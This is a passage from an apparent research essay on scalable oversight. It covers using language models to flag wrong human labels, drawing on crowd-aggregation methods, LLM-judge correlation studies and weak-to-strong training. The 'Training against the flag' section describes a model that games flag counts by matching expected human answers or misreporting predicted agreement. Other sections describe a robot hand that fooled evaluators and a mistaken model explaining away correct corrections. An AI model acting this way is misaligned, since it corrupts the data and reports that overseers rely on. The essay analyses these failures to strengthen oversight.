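The formula for a flag replaces the overall frequency with the language model's confidence about the specific item, and the annotator's matrix with a forecast for that item. Both changes matter for systematic errors. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes, the Dawid–Skene model has no parameter for item difficulty. The related GLAD model has one, but it assumes errors are symmetric, so it can't represent a question that draws people towards one wrong answer in particular.

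The Dawid–Skene model also has to estimate each annotator's reliability from the labels themselves. If 70% of annotators attribute the seasons to Earth's distance from the Sun, and make similar mistakes on most other questions, the model will treat their answers as correct and the better-informed minority as unreliable. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that the model cannot separate "the truth from the lies" when too many annotators always answer wrongly. A language model's own answer can help because it comes from outside the group of annotators. Kerrigan and colleagues tried a version of this with image classifiers, extending the Dawid–Skene model to include the classifier's probabilities. The result could be more accurate than both the people and the classifier without any known answers, though it needed more human labels than the version that used known answers.

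Adding more language models is a poor substitute for outside evidence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors coincided so often that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong. The majority vote was less accurate than Kohli calculated it would be if the models' errors were independent. The Dawid–Skene method and votes weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of that gap, even when they could use the correct answers. Since "correct" here means what most people said, the study can't show how often the models were right and the people wrong.

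### A mistaken model can explain away its corrections

The formula does little to correct a wrong model if that model also predicts that people will disagree with it. Suppose the model assigns A a 99% probability, but B is true. It predicts that people will mark B 85% of the time if A is true and 95% of the time if B is true. Ten overseers independently mark B. Each label multiplies the odds on A by 0.85/0.95, so after ten labels the probability of A is still 97%. Developers who trusted the calculation would flag ten correct labels as probable mistakes.

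If the model had thought that only 2% of people would mark B by mistake, two labels would have lowered its confidence in A to about 4%. It is almost impossible to correct because it believes people are biased. Training could easily produce this belief. A model that has learned the wrong answer, and has also learned that people usually give a different one, can fit all the evidence by treating their answer as a common mistake. Its forecasts of the labels will be excellent, so checking them against actual labels won't reveal the problem.

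Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study the opposite danger in a system that decides whether to accept a label and can ask more people or models to inspect it. If the system treats their judgments as independent when they share a bias, each approval raises its confidence, which can approach certainty even when the label is wrong. The method therefore considers two explanations for the approvals, that the label is right and that a shared bias favours it. If another approval is equally likely under both explanations, more inspections can't distinguish them. Yang and colleagues call this aliasing, the same term Jayabahu used for labels that fit two different probes.

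They prove that asking someone for a new label, rather than just checking the old one, can distinguish between the two explanations under some conditions. In simulations where shared bias made repeated inspections unreliable, tracking the two possibilities jointly rather than separately reduced the combined cost of errors and checks by an average of 4.65%. The gain is modest, and the simulations assumed the error rates were known. With a language model, those rates would be forecasts that might be wrong.

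Developers can guard against both dangers with evidence that depends on neither the overseers' opinions nor the model's. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that AI judges share. In its main test, ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. For flags, the most useful trusted examples would be questions on which the model disagrees with people and predicts that they will be wrong. If the model is right on only half of these, developers should set P(A) near 0.5 for similar items, however high the model's stated confidence.

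### Answers that are more popular than expected

Several labels for the same item can contain information that a single label doesn't. In the example with the tempting wrong answer, people mark B 60% of the time if A is true and 90% of the time if B is true, so B is the majority answer in both cases. But if many people label the item and about 60% choose B, A is probably true, because about 90% would have chosen B if B were true.

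Even a few labels can help. Suppose the chance that A is true again starts at 80%, and five people label the item independently. If all five mark B, the chance falls to 35%. If three mark B and two mark A, it rises to 95%, even though the majority favours B.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to use this idea without knowing the two percentages. They ask each person to answer a question and predict how others will answer it. They then choose the answer that is more common than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

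Take a question on which 65% of people say B and 35% say A (invented figures). Those who say B expect 80% of people to agree with them. Those who say A know that they are in the minority and expect 70% to say B. The average prediction for B is

0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 70% = 76.5%

B received only 65%, less than predicted, while A received 35% when people expected 23.5%. The surprisingly popular answer is A.

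Prelec and colleagues illustrate this with American state capitals. Most people in one of their groups wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, probably because it is a large and famous city. Those who agreed expected nearly everyone else to agree too. Those who disagreed probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be outnumbered. Fewer people therefore answered "yes" than the group had predicted, so their method selected "no".

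Asking people how confident they are would not be enough. The paper proves this with simplified versions of two questions, one about Philadelphia and the other about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. The people in the example reason perfectly from what they know:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
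| Average confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

No rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right, because those figures are identical. Only the predictions differ.

### Why the rule works, and when it fails

The proof for two options starts from the fact that people who vote for an answer have, on average, stronger evidence for it than people who don't. An answer must therefore get more votes when it is true than it would get if it were false. In the Philadelphia example, 33% of people correctly say "no", but only about 5% would say it if Philadelphia were the capital.

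Next, each person is unsure which of these situations is real, so his or her prediction is a weighted average:

predicted share for A = P(A true) × share for A if A is true + P(B true) × share for A if B is true

If A is true, the first share is the actual one and the second is smaller. No one can then predict more than the actual share, and anyone who has doubts predicts less. The average prediction for the right answer is therefore too low, which makes that answer surprisingly popular.

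This argument assumes a very large group whose members share background knowledge, including how often people would give each answer in either situation, and each have a separate piece of private evidence. Real groups only approximate this. Across 490 two-option questions about capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on the capitals questions but only 14% on the general knowledge questions. In the general knowledge study, the average predictions for most questions were between 40% and 60%, which left the rule little chance to overturn a majority.

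The rule finds the answer that best fits what people know, so it can fail if the available evidence is misleading. If nobody knows about the Earth's tilt, there is no informed minority to make "tilt" more popular than expected. People who find the prediction task too hard and guess 50:50 bring the result closer to a majority vote, and someone who wants an answer to win can predict fewer votes for it than they really expect. With more than two options, several answers may be more popular than predicted, so Prelec and colleagues use a more complicated rule.

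Small groups are a further difficulty. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (Pan, Chen and Kong, 2023) studies two experts who each recommend one of two actions and predict the other's recommendation. If nothing is assumed about how the experts' evidence is related, no method of using the predictions has a better worst case than always following the first expert. If the evidence is independent, the predictions help under some assumptions but not others. One overseer and one language model also make a group of two, and their evidence is probably related because the model learned from human writing.

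### Why one model can't replace the crowd

The theorem does not support using a language model's predicted share when applying the rule to real labels, because the model is not a random member of the crowd. It was trained on far more text than any one overseer has read, and its forecast doesn't come from adding one piece of private evidence to knowledge that everyone shares.

The rule depends on people underestimating how many others will get the answer right, which they do because they are unsure of it themselves. A model that can identify the right answer and accurately predict the overseers' answers does not make this error. If it predicts that 70% of people will mark "distance" and 70% do, neither answer is surprisingly popular, even though the model may have correctly identified tilt as the cause.

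Knowledge leakage makes things worse because it can lead the rule to pick the mistake. In the earlier example, a model's confidence in the correct answer, "tilt," raised its forecast of how many people would choose it from 30% to 49.5%, leaving 50.5% for "distance." If 30% of people then mark "tilt," "distance" gets 70% of the labels. This makes "distance" the surprisingly popular answer, so the rule picks it.

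The comparison between possible situations does carry over. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, turned the rule into a statistical model that gives each answer a probability and allows for noise in people's predictions. They explain that 60% of votes for an answer may be evidence against it if 80% of people would have chosen it had it been true. Anyone who knew the expected votes in every possible situation could see which situation matched the actual votes. Those expected votes are normally unknown, so McCoy and Prelec ask people for predictions. A language model might be able to estimate the expected votes directly, which is what the formula for a flag requires.

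### Language models as the crowd

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, applied the idea to groups of language models. They counted, over many questions, how often one model gives a certain answer when another model gives the same answer or a different one. They used these counts to predict each model's answer from the others' answers, without needing an answer key or asking the models to predict one another.

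The surprisingly popular rule did worse than a majority vote. In a simulation with four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, the majority was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular answer 79.9%. The team also proved that, if the models' errors are independent, the rule gives the right answer a smaller average lead than majority voting does.

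In a small example that explains the result, two models are always right and two guess at random. On one question, the first two answer A and the others answer B. Each accurate model's answer is fully predictable from the other's, so their agreement is unsurprising and the rule chooses B.

Ai and colleagues therefore reversed part of the calculation. For each model they use the prediction that would have followed if the other models had given different answers. This gives more influence to models that regularly agree, and in the example it chooses A. They also used the patterns of agreement to estimate each model's accuracy and weighted its votes accordingly. They tested both methods on four models, including GPT-4o, with questions from MMLU, pairs of responses from a preference dataset called UltraFeedback, and predictions of which women would drop out of a telephone programme on maternal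 health:

| Questions | Majority vote | Reversed rule | Weighted votes | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Maternal health | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The improvements over majority voting are consistent but small. On MMLU, the best single model beat every combination, but picking that model would have required an answer key.

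The team suggests that the original rule fails here because language models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds do. That is doubtful as a general explanation, because the nine judges in Kohli's study often made the same mistakes. A method that rewards agreement may also give extra weight to models that share mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested such a case with 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. The majority was right on 17.2% of them, the reversed rule on 18.7% and the weighted votes on 24.8%.

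## Testing the flags and acting on them

Asking a model to predict people's answers takes extra work, so it is worth doing only if the resulting flags find more wrong labels than the model's own disagreements with the labels do. Researchers have already measured how well simple disagreement works, and those results can serve as the baseline.

### What disagreement finds by itself

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) checked four datasets whose labels mark whether a text is factually consistent with a source. One source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled inconsistent with that source, but the models gave "consistent" a 98% probability.

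The researchers used four models, including GPT-4, with four prompts each, and averaged the probabilities. Two of the researchers then judged every item on which the average disagreed with the label, without seeing the label or the models' answer. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Share of disagreements where the label was wrong |
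|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

With 160 items per dataset, this comes to about 182 disagreements and 84 wrong labels, so the label was wrong in 46% of the disagreements. When the models gave their answer a probability above 95%, that share rose to more than two-thirds.

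Nahum and colleagues accepted every label that the models agreed with, so their count of wrong labels is a minimum. Every correction also changed a label to the models' answer, which favours those models in any later comparison. With the corrected labels, GPT-4 rose from third to first among nine models. Much of that rise may be deserved, but nobody looked for errors in the labels that GPT-4 agreed with, and correcting those would have lowered its score.

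In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), Brunello, Curaba and colleagues avoided this problem by checking every item. The two datasets pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. The translations were wrong in 42.5% of 275 FOLIO items and 42% of 100 MALLS items. They then tested whether a language model could have directed reviewers to the errors. Gemma 4 31B labelled each translation right, wrong or uncertain, and rewrote those it labelled wrong or uncertain. A simulated reviewer checked the uncertain items first, then those labelled wrong, then those labelled right, and corrected every error. The table shows how much of each dataset this reviewer had to check before 90% of the translations were right.

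| Starting point and order of review | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original translations, random order | 76% | 76% |
| New translations by the model, random order | 61% | 29% |
| Translations the model accepted or rewrote, in the order of its verdicts | 20% | 5% |

Much of the improvement comes from the model's rewriting. Gemma's new translations of MALLS were 86% right before any review, so the reviewer had only four percentage points to gain. Comparing the last two rows better shows what the verdicts contributed. The simulated reviewer never made a mistake, and GPT-4 wrote the original MALLS translations, so that dataset can't be used to measure human error. But the study does show how many errors the model let through. It accepted about half of the translations in each dataset, and less than 3% of those were wrong.

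Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model answer a question and a second model calculate how probable each word of the answer is. If Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability, which suggests an error. On MMLU, the second model's probabilities detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. For some pairs of models answering trivia questions, however, the first model's uncertainty worked better.

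This method detects models' wrong answers. Developers could try it on human labels by having a model read the overseer's answer, but a common mistake might not surprise a model that has read it many times.

None of the three studies used a prediction of what people would answer. They show how useful disagreement is without one, but not whether adding one would make it more useful.

### A test of the full method

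The flag formula multiplies the model's odds on its own answer by a likelihood ratio taken from the human prediction. If that ratio were the same for every item, the formula would rank the labels the same way as disagreement alone. The human prediction can therefore improve the ranking only by distinguishing items on which people often make the mistake from items on which they rarely do.

A test could have four steps:

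1. Collect questions with answers that experts have verified and labels that real non-experts have given. Include questions that most people get right and questions that most get wrong, and some that have never been published, so that the model can't have read about the mistakes.
2. Before the model sees any label, record its own answer to a neutral question and its predictions of what people would mark if each option were true.
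3. Use some of the items to check calibration and choose settings. Keep the rest for the final test.
4. Rank the remaining labels by each method, and count the wrong ones among those at the top of each list.

Each method must have the same review budget, since checking more labels can find more errors whatever the method. The method that uses only disagreement ranks each label by the probability the model gives to the other answers. The method that uses only human prediction can rank each label by the share of people the model expects to get the question wrong, which doesn't require the model to name the right answer. The full method ranks labels using the formula.

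Two figures describe the result:

precision = wrong labels flagged / all labels flagged

recall = wrong labels flagged / all wrong labels

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labels, 150 of them wrong, and the developers can afford to review 100. The results might look like this (invented figures):

| Method | Wrong labels among the 100 reviewed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15 | 15% | 10% |
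| Human prediction alone | 24 | 24% | 16% |
| Disagreement alone | 48 | 48% | 32% |
| Both | 60 | 60% | 40% |

The comparison between the last two rows depends only on the items that one method flags and the other doesn't. If the two lists have 70 items in common, 40 of them with wrong labels, then the full method found 20 errors in its other 30 items and disagreement found 8 in its 30. That difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the lists had 95 items in common, the test would need to be much larger to tell the methods apart.

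Outside a test, developers won't know the total number of wrong labels, but they can estimate it by reviewing a random sample of unflagged items. In the example, the full method leaves 900 labels unflagged. If 10 of a random 100 are wrong, about 90 errors remain, and recall is about 40%. With a sample of that size, recall could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 28% to 58%. Without a sample, developers can't estimate recall, as in the study of the four factual consistency datasets.

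The method would fail most clearly if the full ranking found no more wrong labels than disagreement alone. Developers should also repeat the test with each item's prediction replaced by the average for the dataset. If the flags work just as well, predicting particular mistakes added nothing to knowing people's general error rate. It would also count against the method if the advantage appeared only on well-known misconceptions, because developers could look those up in a list. The same is true if the extra flags fell mostly on labels from overseers who knew more than the average person, because reviewers would then be checking the best labels in the dataset.

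Researchers could use the same data to test whether predicting mistakes is a sign of knowledge. On questions that most people get wrong, they would check whether the model answers correctly more often when it accurately predicts people's wrong answers. They might find no such link even if the flags worked.

Existing datasets meet only some of the requirements. The science questions that Sadler and Sonnert gave to students have known answers and thousands of recorded responses, but researchers chose them because teachers already knew the misconceptions. SummEval, which Nahum and colleagues also used, has 1,600 summaries rated by both crowd workers and experts. In SummEval too, labels that the models confidently disagreed with were more likely to be far from the experts' ratings. But an expert's rating of a summary's coherence is still an opinion. A trial run on quirky models, which make mistakes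 on cue, would take little effort, though those mistakes are artificial.

### Mistakes that raise no flag

Precision doesn't measure errors the model shares with the overseers, because those errors are never flagged. If the model makes the same mistake as the overseers on 75 of the 150 wrong labels, flags based on its disagreement with the labels can't exceed 50% recall, however well it predicts the overseers' answers.

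A model's answers might even reflect some popular misconceptions more often than people's do. For *When Machines Get It Wrong*, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) gave 18 myths and 10 true statements about autism to 178 people in Spain and to May 2025 versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. They reported error rates of 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models.

The comparison is doubtful because the study's figures for each statement give an error rate of about 24% for people, not 36.2%. On average, 22% of people agreed with a myth and 28% failed to agree with a true statement. The reported figure is much closer to 37%, the average rate of agreement with all the statements, true and false. If the models' 44.8% is also a rate of agreement, it doesn't show that they made more errors, because someone who answered perfectly would agree with 10 of the 28 statements, or 36%. The study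 doesn't report the models' results on individual statements, so readers can't check this or see whether the models agreed with the same myths as the people.

The study does illustrate how models and people could come to share an error. It suggests that models learn a distorted picture of autism from texts that describe it mainly as a deficit. In the survey, 37% of people agreed that autism makes people react unpredictably. If an overseer marks that statement as true and the model has learned the same thing from such texts, the method won't flag the label. The comparison with students' answers described earlier is better evidence that models and people share mistakes.

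### How training copies errors

Training a model on the overseers' labels can make it share more of their errors. Burns and colleagues showed the extent of this effect in their main experiments, which trained models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller models.

On ordinary language tasks, the largest students often closed about half of the accuracy gap, so they did not simply reproduce their supervisors' mistakes. The task closest to what overseers do used the human preference data that OpenAI trained ChatGPT's reward models on, and there students usually closed only about 10% of the gap.

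Students still copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the preference data often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have closed about 5 percentage points more of the gap on preferences and 15 on language tasks, but the researchers could identify that moment only because they had the correct answers.

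Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to human supervisors, because their mistakes are far more common in the text that models learn from.

Later theory tries to explain why students don't copy everything. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several earlier explanations. The student may be able to represent more than its teacher, its training may include stronger restraints against fitting every detail, or training may stop before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. Another line of work, described in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), relates the student's improvement to its misfit, meaning how far its predictions depart from the teacher's labels:

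student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit 0.12 and the leftover term ε 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that reproduces every label has no misfit and so no guaranteed improvement. This result often depends on assuming that the student can represent the truth, and a large ε can cancel the benefit, so disagreement with the teacher is not always a sign of improvement.

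When flagging labels, the model's own answer should come from a copy that has not trained on the labels under review. A copy trained on those labels may have learned the mistakes it is supposed to find.

### Questions that nobody can settle

We can measure precision only where someone can find out which labels were wrong. If experts can't settle a question, their review of a flag only adds another opinion. They may also share the overseer's mistake and so record a correct flag as a false alarm.

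Collecting more opinions doesn't remove this difficulty. Li and Cai prove for linear learners that comparing supervisors reveals how their errors differ but not the error they have in common. In one of their examples, two supervisors give exactly the same labels under two possible truths. The best student would give the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 and the second 3/8 under one truth, and the reverse under the other. Developers can't tell which weights are right even with unlimited unlabelled data, so they need some trusted answers. The number they need depends on how many differences between the supervisors' lessons remain unresolved, which may be far fewer than the number of features the student can represent.

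Developers can measure precision on similar questions with known answers and assume that it also applies to questions without them. This is risky for difficult questions, because a model's confidence may be well calibrated on those that experts can answer and badly calibrated on those they can't. If future events will settle a question, developers can also wait for the outcome, but this may take years.

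### Training against the flag

Flags can lose their value if developers use them as a training target. Suppose developers reward a model for having fewer flagged labels because they think this means better data. The model can avoid a flag by changing its own answer to match the one it expects from people, as the human simulator does in the vault example. It can also report that people will agree with it when it expects them not to. Either change lowers the number of flags without correcting a label.

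No study seems to have tried this with predicted human answers. Burns and colleagues leave open the related question of whether a reward model that has learned well from weak labels would remain accurate when another model trains to get high scores from it. They measured accuracy on fixed data, where no model was being trained to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

The safest course is to keep flags out of the reward and compute them with a frozen copy of the model. Training on labels that reviewers have corrected is less dangerous than using flags in the reward, but the model's answers still influence which labels get corrected. Developers should therefore repeat the test on verified items after each round of training.

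### Reviewing a flagged item

An expert should review a flagged item without seeing the model's answer. A confident answer with a fluent explanation could persuade the expert, and the verdict would no longer be a separate check. Nahum and colleagues hid both the label and the models' answer from their experts and shuffled the items. Mixing in some unflagged items would also help, because reviewers may look harder for faults if they know every item is suspect. The unflagged items also provide the sample needed to estimate recall.

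Experts disagree too. The two experts in that study initially gave the same judgment on 75.7% of the items, and on 93.2% after discussing their differences. Some disputes have no single right answer. Brunello and colleagues found that 17.8% of the FOLIO items and 51% of the MALLS items contained English with more than one defensible translation. Reviewers therefore need a way to mark a question as ambiguous or the evidence as insufficient. If they can choose only between the label and the model's answer, such items will make the flags look better or worse than they are.

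After giving a first verdict, the expert can ask the model for evidence that someone can check without trusting the model. For the seasons, the evidence could be that July is winter in Australia, which a reviewer can confirm in a minute and the distance explanation can't account for. For a calculation, it might be a short program, and for a historical claim, a passage in a named document. Asking the model for an argument would be less useful, since a good argument for a wrong answer can sound much like one for a right answer.

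FOLIO used such a check. Each item in its main task gives some premises and a conclusion, with a label for whether the conclusion follows. A logic program worked out the answers from formal translations of the items, and its answer differed from the label 18% of the time. The program could prove that something was wrong with an item, but a person had to find the cause. Most of the conflicts came from faulty translations, and some from background knowledge that the premises had left out. The team corrected 17 labels, or 8.4%.

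### Reading a label as evidence of a belief

A wrong label can still be informative if developers know what the overseer believed when giving it. Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea mathematically in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera. Evaluators watching the video approved because they thought the hand had grasped the ball. Ordinary training would reward the hovering, but if developers knew what the evaluators believed, they could apply the approval to grasping instead.

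In the theory, an evaluator judges behaviour by its features, such as whether a program works or has a security hole. The rating is

rating = sum over features of (how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present) × (how much the evaluator values it)

Developers know the ratings and, for the moment, the beliefs. They want to work out the values, and then apply them to the features that are really present. Here is a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, with invented ratings for three programs that all work:

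| Program | Security hole | What the evaluator believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | works, no hole | 2 |
| 2 | yes | works, no hole | 2 |
| 3 | yes | works, has a hole | −3 |

The first rating shows that working code is worth 2. The third rating, −3, shows that a hole is worth −5, because 2 − 5 = −3. The second program has a hole that the evaluator missed, so the developers correct its rating from 2 to −3, using only the evaluator's own values.

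Without the third program, this would be impossible. The evaluator would never have knowingly rated a program with a hole, so any value for a hole would fit the ratings, even a positive one. Lang and Forré call this uncertainty the ambiguity, and show that it disappears if the features of everything the AI might do can be built up, by adding and subtracting, from combinations that the evaluator has at some time believed were present. In practice, the method can correct a kind of fault that overseers often miss only if they sometimes notice it.

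The developers must also know the evaluator's beliefs, which is the hard part. The paper suggests using a capable language model's activations to represent the features, and instructing the model to consider the input as a typical human evaluator would. An earlier, less capable version of the model might also have some of the evaluator's blind spots. The researchers have not tested this part of their proposal, which they call the most speculative. They note that a model may imitate a person in its output without changing its activations to match.

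Knowledge leakage would be particularly harmful here. Suppose the model detects the hole in the second program and wrongly predicts that the evaluator noticed it too. The rating of 2 would then seem to show that the evaluator doesn't mind security holes, and reinterpretation would treat an oversight as a preference.

For a factual label such as "distance" as the explanation of the seasons, the method would assume that the overseer wants the correct explanation and believes distance is correct. Training would then reward the correct explanation, which would most likely have to come from the model's own answer. Reinterpreting a label can therefore amount to replacing it with the model's opinion. If the overseer is available, it is better to ask them what they believed before changing the label.

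### When the flag and the person disagree

The simplest way to act on a flag is to replace the label automatically. On the four factual consistency datasets, doing this for every disagreement would have corrected 84 labels but made 98 correct ones wrong. Replacing only the labels with which the model disagreed most confidently would have worked better, since more than two-thirds of those were wrong. Nahum and colleagues tried this on training data and improved the resulting models by up to 4%. At high confidence, reversing the labels worked better than deleting the items.

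Burns and colleagues provide further evidence for trusting the model. They changed the training to reinforce the student's confident predictions even when these contradicted the supervisor. On language tasks with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap closed from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change helped little or did harm on some datasets, for example where the student was only slightly stronger than the supervisor. The researchers could tell where it helped because they had the correct answers.

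The main difficulty is that reversing every label a model contradicts can improve one dataset and damage another. Suppose a model contradicts 90% of wrong labels and 5% of right ones. If 200 of 1,000 labels were wrong, it would contradict 180 wrong labels and 40 right ones, and reversing those 220 would reduce the errors from 200 to 60. If only 20 were wrong, it would contradict 18 wrong labels and 49 right ones, and reversing those would increase the errors from 20 to 51. Brunello and colleagues saw this kind of damage when they applied their method to 213 logic translations that were already correct. Accepting the models' rewrites introduced errors into up to 5% of them.

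A label is worth reviewing when review costs less, on average, than either keeping the label or reversing it. Let *p* be the probability that the label is wrong, *L* the cost of leaving a wrong label in the data and *c* the cost of a review. For simplicity, assume that review always finds the right answer. Keeping the label costs *pL* on average, and reversing it costs (1 − *p*)*L*, so review is cheapest when *p* lies between *c*/*L* and 1 − *c*/*L*. If a wrong label costs ten times as much as a review, any label with a probability between 10% and 90% of being wrong is worth reviewing.

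Above 90%, the calculation favours reversing the label without asking anyone, but the 90% is the model's own estimate. As in the earlier example of the ten overseers, a mistaken model can explain away correct labels as common human errors. Automatic reversal would then remove the labels that could have exposed the mistake, and later training on the altered data would make the model more confident. This can happen on a particular subject even when reversal improves the labels on average. A flag should therefore lead to a review, and developers who reverse labels in bulk should keep the originals and have people check a random sample of the reversals.

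Ignoring correct flags also causes harm. A model trained on wrong labels learns the overseers' mistakes, and a test with wrong labels marks correct answers as errors. Gemma 4's measured accuracy on FOLIO rose from 50.9% to 74.2% after Brunello and colleagues corrected the dataset, so about half of its apparent errors were errors in the test. A developer relying on the old figure could have rejected the model or trained it to imitate the faulty translations.

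Reviewers who reject a flag should record their reason and the evidence they used. If the correct answers later become known, developers can count how often reviewers wrongly rejected flags on each subject. A high rate would be a reason to bring in different experts or ask for stronger evidence before rejecting more flags on that subject.
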